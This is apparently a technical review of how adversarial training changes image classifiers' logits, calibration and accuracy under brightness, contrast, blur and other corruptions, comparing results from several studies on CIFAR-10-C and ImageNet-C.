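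In the published curves, the scale instead rises as sharpness increases. Read literally, this means that sharpened pictures have shorter logits, which usually goes with lower confidence. Yet in the main paper, Teterwak and colleagues write that the robust classifier has "lower confidence for blurry low contrast images".

A change in the direction of the logits could explain this conflict for blurred pictures, but not for sharpened ones. Suppose blurring changes the logits from (4, 1, 0) to (2.5, 2, 1.5). The new vector is shorter and the network is less confident, but the scale is still below 1, at 0.96, because the vector has also turned. For sharpened pictures, a scale above 1 always means that the altered logits are shorter, even if the vector has turned, because cos θ is never more than 1.

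Perhaps the robust network's logits are longest for the original picture, and both blurring and sharpening shorten them. A simpler explanation is that the researchers fitted the altered logits as a multiple of the original ones and printed the formula the wrong way round. In that case, sharper pictures have longer logits, as the main paper implies. This would also make sense of the standard network's brightness curve, whose peak of 1 at the original brightness would mean that any brightening or darkening shortens the logits or changes their direction. The shift formula may also be reversed, in which case a rising curve means that brighter pictures have a higher average logit, not a lower one as the printed formula implies. Comparing the lengths and averages of the logits directly would settle both questions.

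Teterwak and colleagues also give conflicting accounts of the size of these effects. In the text, they write that sharpness produces much larger shifts and scales in the robust network, but in the caption to that network's plot of scale against sharpness, they describe the fitted values as "much smaller magnitude". The caption also mentions a brightness factor, although the plot is about sharpness, so they probably adapted it from another caption. The text is the better guide because it agrees with their caption for the standard network's plot.

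### A single robust network

The robust network did not have adversarial training in the strict sense. Qin and colleagues trained it with a penalty that keeps the loss nearly linear around each training picture. They measure the departure from linearity as

γ = max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of | ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δ · ∇ℓ(x) |

Here ℓ(x) + δ · ∇ℓ(x) is the loss that the gradient at x predicts for the altered picture, and γ is the largest error in that prediction within the training radius. They prove that for every permitted δ,

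| ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) | ≤ | δ · ∇ℓ(x) | + γ

If both terms on the right are small, no attack within the radius can raise the loss by much. Training therefore minimises the loss on the original picture plus a weighted sum of these two terms. Adversarial training searches for the change that raises the loss most, whereas this method searches for the change at which the linear prediction is most wrong. The two methods have the same aim, but the networks they produce may respond differently to brightness or sharpness.

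Qin and colleagues trained ResNet-152 on ImageNet at two radii and compared it with adversarially trained versions on 1,000 test pictures:

| Training method | Radius | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local linearisation | 4/255 | 72.7% | 47.0% |
| Adversarial training | 4/255 | 69.2% | 39.7% |
| Local linearisation | 16/255 | 51.2% | 6.1% |
| Adversarial training | 16/255 | 64.1% | 6.3% |

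Teterwak and colleagues don't state which radius they used to train their robust network, and the choice could easily affect its logits. A network trained at 4/255 would be fairly accurate and substantially resistant to attack, while one trained at 16/255 would misclassify nearly half of all unaltered pictures and have hardly any resistance to attacks of the size it trained on.

The robust and standard networks may also differ in ways other than their training. Qin and colleagues used softplus, a smooth function, in place of the ReLU that ResNets normally apply between layers. The 64×64-pixel inputs are also much smaller than the pictures ImageNet classifiers usually receive. Because the effect of a sharpness setting depends on picture size, the curves may look different at full size.

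Teterwak and colleagues do not report accuracy at any brightness or sharpness setting, so the robust network's larger response could be harmless or come with many new errors.

### Comparing networks with different logit sizes

Comparing logit changes between networks is risky because adversarial training makes logits smaller. In *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks*, Seguin, Ndirango and colleagues (2021) trained 18-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with and without adversarial training. They used ten-step projected gradient descent at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 and repeated each training run three times. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 94.5% for the standard networks and 74.0% for the adversarially trained ones. Under attack, accuracy was 0% and 41.5%, respectively.

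The largest logit for each picture was much lower on average in the adversarially trained networks. The gap between the two largest logits was also much smaller on average, most often close to zero and rarely above 5. These differences largely disappeared on the training pictures late in training, as the networks overfitted, but persisted on test pictures. Comparisons should therefore use test pictures.

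The same drop in the top logit can reduce confidence much more when the logits are small. Suppose a standard network gives a picture the logits (12, 3, 0) and an adversarially trained one gives it (4, 1, 0). If blurring lowers the top logit by 2 in both, the standard network's confidence falls from 99.99% to 99.90%, while the adversarially trained network's falls from 94% to 67%.

Comparing raw changes in logits can also make an adversarially trained network look more stable than it is. If blurring reduces all the logits by a quarter, the standard network's top logit falls by 3 and the adversarially trained network's by only 1. Adversarial training then seems to have made the network three times as stable, even though both networks' logits shrank by the same proportion. A fair comparison therefore has to divide each change by a measure of the size of that network's logits.

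In the fits of Teterwak and colleagues, the scale is already a ratio and needs no correction for logit size, but the shift does. If their robust network has smaller logits than the standard one, the correction would make the difference between the two networks' shifts even larger. They report only indirect evidence about logit size. For ten random classes, they measured how far each picture's logits lay from its class average. The mean distance was 43.8 in the robust network and 42.3 in the standard one, so the spread was about the same. They interpret the difference as a sign that the standard network groups its classes more tightly, but this is weak evidence because the difference is only 3% and they don't compare it with the distance between classes.

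Seguin and colleagues ranked pictures by each network's confidence, using softmax probability because it is normalised. Raw logits gave similar results. Within each class, they counted the pictures whose rank differed between two networks by more than half the length of the list. These made up 11.8% of pictures on average when they compared a standard network with an adversarially trained one, but only about 1.1% when they compared two adversarially trained networks. The adversarially trained networks were most confident about objects with a clear shape on a plain background.

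Their results also complicate the idea that a logit vector's direction represents content and its length represents appearance. They searched for pictures whose logit vectors pointed in similar directions. In the adversarially trained networks, these pictures shared colours and shapes, sometimes across different classes, whereas in the standard networks they mostly shared a class but looked different. If colour affects the direction of the logits, a brightness change that alters colours may turn the vector as well as change its length.

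Small logits also don't make a network robust. Seguin and colleagues trained new networks on unaltered pictures to reproduce the logits of an adversarially trained one, and these copies reached 30.4% accuracy under attack. The researchers then kept the same logit values but assigned them to classes in a standard network's ranking order. Copies trained on these reassigned logits had 0% accuracy under attack. The size of the logits alone is therefore weak evidence of robustness, and the same may be true of a change in their size.

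### A score for fluctuating logits

Sietzen, Lechner and colleagues (2021), in *Interactive Analysis of CNN Robustness*, measured logit changes in a way that includes a correction for size. They built a web tool that shows how a classifier's outputs change as a user alters a three-dimensional scene, for instance by rotating an object, changing its lighting or blurring the background. To check what users had noticed, they defined a fluctuation score. It starts from a reference picture and the ten classes with the highest logits for it, and adds up the changes over a series of altered pictures v:

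score = Σᵥ ‖ z₁₀ − z₁₀(v) ‖₂ / s

Here z₁₀ contains the reference picture's top ten logits, z₁₀(v) contains the logits of the same ten classes for the altered picture, and s is the standard deviation of all the reference picture's logits. If one network's logits are always three times another's, its distance and s are also three times as large, so both networks get the same score.

However, the score doesn't distinguish harmless changes from harmful ones. The table shows the score for three small examples, each using all three classes and one altered picture. It also shows the two least-squares fits, calculated with the formulas as printed.

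| Original logits | Altered logits | Shift | Scale | Fluctuation score | New label? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1, 0) | (5, 2, 1) | −1 | 0.73 | 1.02 | No |
| (4, 1, 0) | (2, 0.5, 0) | 0.83 | 2 | 1.21 | No |
| (1.1, 1, 0) | (1, 1.1, 0) | 0 | 1.00 | 0.28 | Yes |

The only example with a new label has the lowest fluctuation score, a shift of zero and a scale of almost exactly 1. In the top row, the altered logits differ from the original ones only by a constant, yet the best-fitting scale is 0.73, so the shift and scale fits don't measure independent things. This overlap would be smaller with a thousand classes whose logits average close to zero, but fitting the shift and scale together would avoid it.

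Sietzen and colleagues applied the score to rotation, not to brightness or blur. They rendered four 3D objects from seven horizontal angles between −70° and 70°, at two camera heights and two distances, and compared a standard 50-layer ResNet with an adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained network had a considerably higher score for three of the four objects, so its logits were less stable under rotation even after the correction for size. The same method would work for brightness if a series of brightness settings replaced the angles.

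In their tool, blurring the background behind a racing car hardly changed the standard network's predictions. The adversarially trained network gave the correct class a probability of 11% with a grass background and 7% with a plain green one. This is a single scene, but a larger test also found that the adversarially trained ResNet depended more on backgrounds. It correctly classified 12.3% of photographs with misleading backgrounds, compared with 22.3% for the standard network and 11.1% for guessing. Blurring a whole photograph also blurs its background, so part of a network's response to blur may come from the background rather than the object.

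### Traces of sharpening in other networks

Networks without any adversarial training can still record how a picture was processed. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues, 2025) studied 47 encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers for other programs to use. This list, called an embedding, plays much the same role as the features that enter a classifier's last layer. The encoders included ordinary ImageNet classifiers, self-supervised networks, which learn from pictures without labels, and vision-language models such as CLIP, which learn to match pictures with captions. The researchers describe none of them as adversarially trained.

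Researchers processed pictures in various ways and trained a linear classifier to identify the processing from each picture's embedding alone. For sharpening, they set the sharpness factor to 1, 2 or 4. With some vision-language models, the classifier identified the factor more than 80% of the time, compared with a third of the time for guessing. It did similarly well at identifying the amount of resizing and of JPEG compression. Self-supervised encoders generally retained the least information about processing.

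This method detects whether an embedding contains information about sharpening, but it doesn't measure how far sharpening moves the embedding, because a linear classifier can find even a small movement if it is consistent. To see whether these traces of sharpening affect recognition, Ramos and colleagues labelled ImageNet test pictures by their ten most similar training pictures. When all the training pictures had a different sharpening setting from the test picture, accuracy typically fell only slightly. In some encoders, it fell much more when training pictures of the wrong classes shared the test picture's setting and those of the right class did not. These encoders then tended to match pictures by how they had been processed as well as by what they showed.

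Ramos and colleagues suspected that the self-supervised encoders retained less information about image processing because their training includes random colour changes and blurring. To test this, they trained a CLIP-style model with and without such changes, both from scratch and starting from an existing model. The random changes greatly reduced the traces of processing in the embeddings and the effect of those traces on recognition. They also made the embeddings less sensitive to sharpening, without any adversarial training. Other factors must also matter, since some vision-language models trained without these changes retained relatively little information about JPEG compression.

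## Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C as the training radius grows

Shifts in the logits don't show how many pictures a network gets wrong, so researchers have used CIFAR-10-C to test networks that differ mainly in their training radius. As the radius grows from zero, accuracy under defocus blur rises and then falls. Accuracy on brightened pictures declines slowly along with clean accuracy, while accuracy at low contrast drops from the start.

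### Early results at a radius of 8/255

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, compared two public CIFAR-10 networks from Madry and colleagues. One had standard training and the other had adversarial training at the usual ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. They had a geometric reason to expect that adversarial training would help with random noise. Suppose a linear classifier has an error rate of μ on copies of a picture with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. The ℓ2 distance from the original picture to the decision boundary is then

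d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1 puts the boundary 0.23 away. If training doubled the distance to the boundary, the error rate under the same noise would fall to about two in a million. Real networks followed this formula fairly closely, so a network that resists small attacks should also make fewer errors in noise.

The results for noise agreed with this, but those for contrast and fog went the other way:

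| Corruption | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 59.3% | 82.8% |
| Glass blur | 51.1% | 80.2% |
| Gaussian blur | 75.3% | 82.1% |
| Zoom blur | 79.9% | 82.8% |
| Motion blur | 81.2% | 80.5% |
| Defocus blur | 85.5% | 83.5% |
| Brightness | 94.0% | 87.1% |
| Contrast | 92.2% | 77.0% |
| Fog | 90.4% | 72.7% |
| Average of all corruptions tested | 76.3% | 80.9% |

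The loss on contrast grew with severity:

| Contrast severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 94.73% | 94.22% | 93.67% | 92.51% | 85.66% |
| Adversarial training | 86.65% | 84.59% | 82.09% | 76.40% | 55.29% |

Between the mildest and strongest contrast settings, the standard network's accuracy fell by 9 points and the adversarially trained network's fell by 31. The adversarially trained network was therefore more sensitive to contrast, as well as less accurate overall. On brightness, though, it scored 87.1%, about the same as at the mildest contrast and fog settings, so most of the 7-point loss there probably comes from lower clean accuracy.

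Ford and colleagues also trained networks on pictures with random Gaussian noise. At the strongest contrast setting, these networks were even less accurate, scoring 19.4% after training on mild noise and 18.0% after training on strong noise. Guessing would give 10%. Evidently, training on random noise can make a network sensitive to contrast, even without any search for worst-case changes.

### Nine training radii

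Kireev and colleagues trained 18-layer ResNets at nine ℓ2 radii from 0 (standard training) to 1. Besides adding adversarial perturbations, they only flipped and cropped the training images, so no network was trained on brightness or contrast changes. The table gives accuracy for seven of the radii, averaged over the five severities. The accuracies at the other two, 0.08 and 0.15, all lie between those at the neighbouring radii.

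| Corruption | 0 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 93.3% | 93.2% | 93.0% | 92.0% | 90.2% | 85.4% | 79.0% |
| Contrast | 76.4% | 72.3% | 65.9% | 63.5% | 59.3% | 50.5% | 44.0% |
| Fog | 88.5% | 86.7% | 80.8% | 77.5% | 71.5% | 61.5% | 54.1% |
| Defocus blur | 83.8% | 84.5% | 86.2% | 87.1% | 86.5% | 83.7% | 78.6% |
| Glass blur | 56.6% | 62.7% | 72.9% | 77.2% | 81.6% | 81.5% | 76.7% |
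| Average of 15 corruptions | 74.6% | 78.2% | 81.9% | 83.4% | 82.9% | 79.4% | 73.7% |

Accuracy peaks at a radius of 0.1 for defocus blur and 0.2 for glass blur. For contrast, the best radius is zero. Accuracy at low contrast is already 4 points lower at a radius of 0.01. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture, changes each value by less than a twentieth of one intensity level.

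This early loss counts against the simplest version of an idea from the theory above, that a network learns to ignore any pattern faint enough for its training attacks to erase. In a picture whose pixel values have a spread of 0.20, the pattern remaining at the highest contrast severity has an ℓ2 size of about 0.15 × 0.20 × 55.4, or 1.7. An attack of size 0.1 can remove only about 6% of it, and an attack of size 0.01 less than 1%, yet accuracy falls at both radii. More likely, it falls because adversarial training changes which features the network relies on.

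With standard training, average accuracy on the contrast corruption was 92.2% in Ford and colleagues' test but 76.4% here. Preprocessing may explain the difference, since per-image standardisation would cancel most of the contrast change. Adversarial training lowered accuracy at low contrast in both studies.

### Opposite changes behind the average

Average accuracy is almost the same at radius 0 (74.6%) and radius 1 (73.7%), but the two networks have very different weaknesses. Between radius 0 and radius 1, accuracy rises from 47.1% to 78.4% under Gaussian noise and falls from 76.4% to 44.0% under the contrast corruption.

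Average accuracy is highest at a training radius of 0.1, where it is 8.8 points above standard training. Accuracy improves on 12 of the 15 corruptions and falls on brightness, contrast and fog. About two-thirds of the net gain comes from the three kinds of noise, and without them the average rises by only 3.7 points. The measured benefit of adversarial training therefore depends heavily on which corruptions the benchmark includes. An average over just brightness, contrast and defocus blur would fall from 84.5% to 80.9%.

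Kireev and colleagues write that adversarial training improves performance on each corruption type, by which they mean the benchmark's four categories. Averaging their figures for individual corruptions gives:

| Category | Radius 0 | Radius 0.05 | Radius 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 52.9% | 74.7% | 81.6% |
| Blur | 74.8% | 81.3% | 83.2% |
| Weather, including brightness | 86.3% | 87.0% | 85.8% |
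| Digital, including contrast | 79.2% | 83.0% | 82.6% |

At a radius of 0.05, the claim holds for all four categories. At 0.1, the radius Kireev and colleagues recommend, accuracy on the weather category is about half a point below standard training, because the loss on fog outweighs the gains on snow and frost. The digital category improves despite a loss on contrast, because accuracy rises by 13 points for pixelation and 11 for JPEG compression. At both radii, the claim fails for some individual corruptions, as Kireev and colleagues note for contrast, fog and brightness.

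These category averages use 82.8% for snow at radius 0. The published table of radii lists 84.7% at radius 0 and 82.8% at radius 0.01, but the overall averages match only if those two figures are swapped. Another table in the same paper also gives 82.8% for snow with standard training.

Chance is unlikely to explain a 13-point loss on contrast. When Kireev and colleagues ran a related training method with three random seeds, its average accuracy across corruptions had a standard deviation of 0.2 points. They chose the radius of 0.1 using the same 15 corruptions they report, which could have inflated the reported accuracy, but choosing it on the benchmark's four extra corruptions gave the same radius.

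### Drop from clean accuracy

Clean accuracy was 95.1% with standard training and 93.6% at a radius of 0.1. Subtracting each corruption accuracy from the same network's clean accuracy shows how many points the corruption cost:

| Corruption | Drop at radius 0 | Drop at radius 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 1.8 points | 1.6 points |
| Contrast | 18.7 points | 30.1 points |
| Fog | 6.6 points | 16.1 points |
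| Defocus blur | 11.3 points | 6.5 points |
| Glass blur | 38.5 points | 16.4 points |
| Average of 15 corruptions | 20.5 points | 10.2 points |

The small loss of accuracy on brightened pictures disappears in this comparison because adversarial training made the network slightly less accurate on clean pictures too, and brightening lowered its accuracy no more than before. Of the 12.9 points lost on pictures with altered contrast, lower clean accuracy accounts for only 1.5, and added sensitivity to contrast accounts for the other 11.4. The drop in accuracy from defocus blur shrank by more than 40%.

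The same distinction explains an apparent conflict between the two studies. In Ford and colleagues' test, the adversarially trained network was less accurate under defocus blur than the standard network (83.5% versus 85.5%), but it was also less sensitive to blur. Blur lowered its accuracy by roughly 4 points from a clean accuracy of about 87%, a figure estimated from the mildest corruptions. The standard network lost roughly 9 points from a clean accuracy of about 95%.

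At a training radius of 0.1, the drop in accuracy shrank for blur, grew for contrast and stayed about the same for brightness, which the benchmark increases but never reduces. If resistance to pixel attacks generally made classifiers more stable, these drops would have shrunk together.

Brightening may not stay harmless at larger radii. Among the corruptions, the radius-1 network is most accurate on JPEG compression, at 81.5%, and it is presumably at least as accurate on unaltered pictures. If so, brightening lowers its accuracy by at least 2.5 points, a larger drop than the standard network's, and low contrast lowers it by at least 37.5 points.

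### Other training methods with the same weakness

Kireev and colleagues tested several other methods on the same architecture, tuning the strength of each for the best average accuracy on corrupted pictures. One was a gradient penalty, which trains the network so that its loss changes less quickly as pixel values change. Another was AdvProp, which trains on both unaltered and attacked pictures, with separate batch-normalisation layers for each. At test time, it uses only the batch-normalisation layers for unaltered pictures.

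| Training | Clean | Brightness | Contrast | Fog | Defocus blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.1% | 93.3% | 76.4% | 88.5% | 83.8% |
| Gradient penalty | 93.4% | 91.9% | 68.1% | 83.1% | 83.9% |
| Gaussian noise on all pictures | 92.5% | 91.0% | 58.4% | 71.5% | 78.8% |
| Gaussian noise on half the pictures | 93.2% | 91.2% | 66.3% | 78.7% | 86.5% |
| AdvProp | 94.7% | 92.8% | 68.6% | 88.2% | 87.1% |
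| Adversarial, ℓ2 radius 0.1 | 93.6% | 92.0% | 63.5% | 77.5% | 87.1% |

Every method lowers accuracy at low contrast by at least 7 points. The gain on blur is less consistent. Training on noise alone lowers accuracy under defocus blur, perhaps because the network becomes tuned to one noise level. Kireev and colleagues found that the network's loss was lowest at almost exactly the noise level used in training and higher on images with less noise. Mixing unaltered images into the training data reduced this tuning and raised accuracy under defocus blur above the standard network's.

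The gradient penalty lowers accuracy on contrast by 8 points and barely improves it on defocus blur, so the contrast loss isn't simply a side effect of doing better on blur. AdvProp matches adversarial training on defocus blur and loses almost nothing on fog, but it still loses 8 points on contrast. Accuracy on fog and contrast usually falls together, but AdvProp affects them differently, so the fading that both cause in pictures may not be enough to explain both losses.

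### Calibration under corruption

A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 80% of the time when it assigns a probability of 80% to its answer. Kireev and colleagues measured the mismatch using the expected calibration error. They sorted predictions into 15 groups by confidence, then averaged the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighting each group by its number of predictions. Compared with standard training, adversarial training at an ℓ2 radius of 0.1 reduced this error from 16.6% to 10.5% on corrupted pictures but raised it slightly, from 2.9% to 3.7%, on unaltered pictures.

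The improvement doesn't seem to come from lower confidence, since the adversarially trained network was probably at least as confident as the standard one but right more often. Average confidence can exceed accuracy by no more than the calibration error, so on corrupted pictures it was at most 91.2% for the standard network and 93.9% for the adversarially trained one. All the CIFAR-10 networks were overconfident, so the true averages are probably near these limits.

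Kireev and colleagues also divided each network's logits by a single number, the temperature, chosen to minimise the calibration error on unaltered pictures. This removes differences that come only from the overall size of the logits. The calibration error on corrupted pictures fell to 11.3% for standard training and 5.8% for adversarial training, so adversarial training kept its advantage.

Calibration error kept falling as the radius grew, even where accuracy fell too, but this is weak evidence of stability. A network that gave each of the ten classes a probability of 10% would be perfectly calibrated but useless, as Kireev and colleagues point out in more general terms. Adversarially trained networks have smaller logits, which can reduce overconfidence without correcting any answers. The calibration figures are averages over all corruptions, so they don't show whether calibration improved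 at low contrast, where accuracy fell.

Adversarial training doesn't guarantee better calibration under every corruption either. In *From Snow to Rain* (2026), models from both standard and adversarial training had accuracy below 70% and calibration error above 30% under the heaviest simulated snow.

### Why averages disagree at the usual ℓ∞ radius

Kireev and colleagues also trained networks at a range of ℓ∞ radii. Average corruption accuracy was highest at 1/255, at 82.7%. At the conventional 8/255 it was 73.8%, slightly worse than the 74.6% of standard training. They explain this by the trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy. A network that makes more mistakes on unaltered pictures starts from a lower accuracy when the corruption is added. The results by ℓ2 radius fit this explanation for blur and brightness, but accuracy under contrast changes drops well before clean accuracy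 has fallen much.

Ford and colleagues had found a gain of 4.6 points at 8/255. They used wider networks, different training settings and a somewhat different set of corruptions, which left out Gaussian noise and included speckle noise and Gaussian blur. At a radius this large, accuracy rises on noise and some blurs but falls on contrast, fog and clean images, so modest differences between studies can determine whether the average rises or falls.

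Later comparisons of averages are also mixed. Croce and colleagues found that the robust networks on their leaderboard tended to do significantly better on CIFAR-10-C, particularly those trained with ℓ2 attacks. *Stylized Adversarial Defense* (2020) reports that a network trained with TRADES did significantly worse than one with standard training. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between a network's outputs for the original and attacked pictures. *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) compares networks that could adjust to the corrupted pictures during testing. Two public robust networks beat the standard one on CIFAR-10-C, one of them by about 5%, but robust networks did worse than the standard one on CIFAR-100-C, the hundred-class version.

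### Larger networks and synthetic training pictures

Adversarial training also raises average corruption accuracy in a larger network. With WRN-28-10, a wider 28-layer network, Kireev and colleagues measured 75.6% with standard training and 85.5% with ℓ2 adversarial training at the best radius. They give only averages for this network, so we can't tell how its accuracy on the contrast corruption changed.

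Current training recipes add large numbers of artificial pictures. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) describes CIFAR-10 training with 1, 20 or 50 million pictures from a diffusion model, an image generator that turns noise into pictures step by step. The original training set has 50,000 pictures. The training attack is ℓ∞ with ten steps and a radius of 8/255, which is still larger than the values Kireev and colleagues found best for corruptions.

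Recent papers seldom give results for individual corruptions. *Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes for Adversarially Robust Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (2025), for example, averages over 19 corruptions and reports that its method beats ordinary adversarial training by 0.57%. Such a small average gain could easily occur alongside a large loss on contrast. It is not yet known whether training on millions of synthetic pictures reduces the contrast loss, and the evidence is indirect.

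*OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested 706 robust networks on shifted test sets, giving equal weight to the 15 corruptions and to four other collections of pictures with the same classes. The large WRN-70-16 network, trained with synthetic pictures, had a clean accuracy of 93.2% and a shifted accuracy of 76.0%. A much smaller 18-layer network scored 83.3% and 64.9%. The larger network was about 10 points more accurate on both kinds of picture, but its accuracy dropped nearly as much under the shifts, by 17.2 points compared with 18.4. Scale and extra data seem to have raised overall accuracy without making the network much less sensitive to the shifts.

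Li and colleagues also attacked the corrupted pictures, using the same ℓ∞ radius as in training, 8/255. Accuracy under attack was on average 32 points lower for contrast and 30 points lower for fog than for ordinary test pictures, compared with 18 points lower across all the shifts. The margin argument predicts the loss at low contrast, but these results don't measure how often the networks misclassify unattacked low-contrast pictures.

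*Robust NAS under adversarial training* (2024) provides the broadest evidence, covering 6,466 network designs, all adversarially trained on CIFAR-10. It reports the rank correlation between the designs' accuracy under attack and their accuracy on each corruption at the highest severity. A correlation of 1 means that the two rankings are identical, and −1 means that one is the reverse of the other. For attacks of size 3/255, the correlation was 0.993 for both brightness and defocus blur, 0.916 for fog and −0.555 for contrast, which was the only one of the 15 corruptions with a negative correlation.

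The high positive correlations are unsurprising, because some of the designs are poor classifiers and a network that has learnt little does badly on nearly everything. The negative correlation for contrast is more striking, since better networks would normally do better there too. However, a rank correlation doesn't measure how large the differences are, and the designs generally did badly on both contrast and fog at this severity. Varying the design can also have the opposite effect to varying the training radius. More robust designs do better in fog, but a larger radius makes the same design do worse. Contrast is the only corruption for which greater robustness goes with lower accuracy in both comparisons.

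## Accuracy on ImageNet-scale tests, and why studies disagreed

On CIFAR-10-C, a small training radius raised average accuracy even though accuracy at low contrast fell. On ImageNet-C, which has larger images, two studies seemed to disagree about average accuracy. One found that adversarially trained networks scored ten points lower than standard ones, and the other found a gain of about one point. However, the studies tested very different networks, and neither showed that adversarial training helps with low contrast.

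### Published robust networks on ImageNet-C

Ford and colleagues left adversarial training out of their ImageNet tests because nobody had yet released a suitable robust network. In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) were able to test two networks with ℓ∞ adversarial training: a 50-layer ResNet and a 152-layer ResNet with an added denoising layer. The table compares their accuracy, averaged over the five severities, with that of standard networks of the same depth.

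| Corruption | ResNet-50, standard | ResNet-50, adversarial | ResNet-152, standard | ResNet-152, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 68.0% | 51.1% | 71.2% | 58.8% |
| Contrast | 39.1% | 7.8% | 42.8% | 9.3% |
| Fog | 45.8% | 5.8% | 49.1% | 4.6% |
| Defocus blur | 38.7% | 21.4% | 45.1% | 22.1% |
| Glass blur | 26.8% | 30.8% | 32.8% | 31.7% |
| Motion blur | 38.7% | 30.4% | 48.4% | 30.9% |
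| Zoom blur | 36.2% | 31.4% | 40.5% | 32.0% |
| Gaussian noise | 29.3% | 20.5% | 35.7% | 35.2% |
| Pixelation | 44.8% | 53.4% | 50.5% | 54.1% |
| JPEG compression | 53.4% | 56.3% | 60.5% | 58.0% |
| Average of 15 corruptions | 39.2% | 29.1% | 45.0% | 35.0% |

Adversarial training cut accuracy by about four-fifths on contrast and about nine-tenths on fog. These two corruptions account for roughly half of the ten-point fall in average accuracy. Across the other 13 corruptions, adversarial training lowered average accuracy by about 6 points for ResNet-50 and 5 for ResNet-152.

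The adversarially trained ResNet-50 resisted attacks but misclassified more than 90% of low-contrast images. Under an ℓ∞ attack of size 0.001, about a quarter of one intensity level, its accuracy fell only from 60.5% to 58.5%, while the standard network's fell from 75.2% to 18.1%.

Those clean accuracies also show how much of each loss comes from the corruption itself:

| Corruption | Drop from clean, standard ResNet-50 | Drop from clean, adversarial ResNet-50 |
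|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 7.2 points | 9.4 points |
| Contrast | 36.1 points | 52.7 points |
| Fog | 29.4 points | 54.7 points |
| Defocus blur | 36.5 points | 39.1 points |
| Glass blur | 48.4 points | 29.7 points |
| Motion blur | 36.5 points | 30.1 points |
| Zoom blur | 39.0 points | 29.1 points |
| Average of 15 corruptions | 36.0 points | 31.4 points |

On average, the corruptions lowered the adversarially trained network's accuracy by fewer points than the standard network's. Its average accuracy on corrupted pictures was still lower because it was already 14.7 points less accurate on clean ones. Contrast and fog were exceptions, since they removed nearly all of the adversarially trained network's accuracy. In relative terms, the adversarially trained network did slightly worse overall, keeping 48% of its clean accuracy on corrupted pictures, compared with 52% for the standard one.

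On ImageNet-C, adversarial training reduced the accuracy drop from glass, motion and zoom blur but slightly increased the drop from defocus blur. On CIFAR-10-C, it had reduced the drop from defocus blur. One possible reason for the difference is that ImageNet-C uses much stronger defocus settings. Its contrast settings are also harsher.

Higher accuracy on noisy images accounted for about two-thirds of the gain in average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, but that improvement is missing on ImageNet-C. Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C has a standard deviation between 0.08 and 0.38. The distances that Kireev and colleagues measured imply about 0.04 to 0.10 for CIFAR-10-C, so the ImageNet-C noise is two to four times as strong. A network could become more tolerant of the weaker noise without handling the stronger noise any better.

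Rusak and colleagues also tested an AlexNet with universal adversarial training, which trains a network to withstand perturbations designed to fool it when added to any picture. Its average accuracy rose from 21.1% to 22.2%, but its accuracy fell on contrast (from 14.7% to 4.8%), fog (18.1% to 4.3%), brightness (43.5% to 36.5%) and defocus blur (18.0% to 13.1%). Large gains on noise, pixelation and JPEG compression offset these losses in the average, which fell slightly when the three kinds of noise were excluded.

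Adversarial training can affect networks differently even on the same corruption. Earlier work on a 100-class subset of ImageNet found that it made networks more robust to JPEG compression and elastic distortions. Rusak and colleagues write that their results contradict this, because their ResNet-152 became slightly less accurate on both. But their ResNet-50 became 2.9 points more accurate on JPEG compression, and its accuracy on elastic distortions stayed about the same.

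### A searched radius on ImageNet-100

Kireev and colleagues objected that earlier studies had used published robust networks without adjusting the training radius. Trying many radii on the full ImageNet would have taken too much computing time, so they used ImageNet-100, which keeps every tenth class. They trained 18-layer ResNets on 224×224 images and chose the radius with the best average accuracy on the corruptions.

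| Training | Clean accuracy | Average corruption accuracy | Calibration error on corrupted pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 86.6% | 47.5% | 10.0% |
| ℓ∞ adversarial | 86.5% | 47.7% | 12.4% |
| ℓ2 adversarial | 86.3% | 48.4% | 9.4% |

The best gain is 0.9 points, compared with 8.8 on CIFAR-10-C. Mixing noisy pictures into the training data, which overlaps with the benchmark's own noise corruptions, gained 7.7. The results by severity suggest that the gain from ℓ2 training is real but limited to the heavier distortions:

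| Severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 70.9% | 58.7% | 47.3% | 35.2% | 25.4% |
| ℓ2 adversarial | 70.1% | 58.3% | 47.8% | 37.0% | 27.9% |

The five ℓ2 figures average 48.2%, not the 48.4% given elsewhere in the paper, so the gain may be nearer 0.7 points. It is small either way, and the researchers repeated training with different random seeds only on CIFAR-10.

Another network in the study shows how clean accuracy affects these comparisons. It was trained with perceptual adversarial training, which limits the attack using a neural network's measure of how different two pictures look, instead of a pixel norm. Its clean accuracy was 71.5% and its average corruption accuracy was 45.2%, both below the standard network's. But corruption lowered its accuracy by only 26 points, compared with 39 for the standard network, and at severity 5 it was more accurate than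 the standard network, at 29.1%. It was also a larger network trained by another group, so the training method may not explain all of the difference.

The improvement in calibration on CIFAR-10-C mostly did not carry over to ImageNet-scale tests. ℓ∞ training raised the calibration error on corrupted images, while ℓ2 training lowered it slightly. Rescaling each network's logits by a temperature chosen on clean images removed the ℓ2 advantage, leaving errors of 6.4% for standard training, 6.5% for ℓ2 training and 10.9% for ℓ∞ training.

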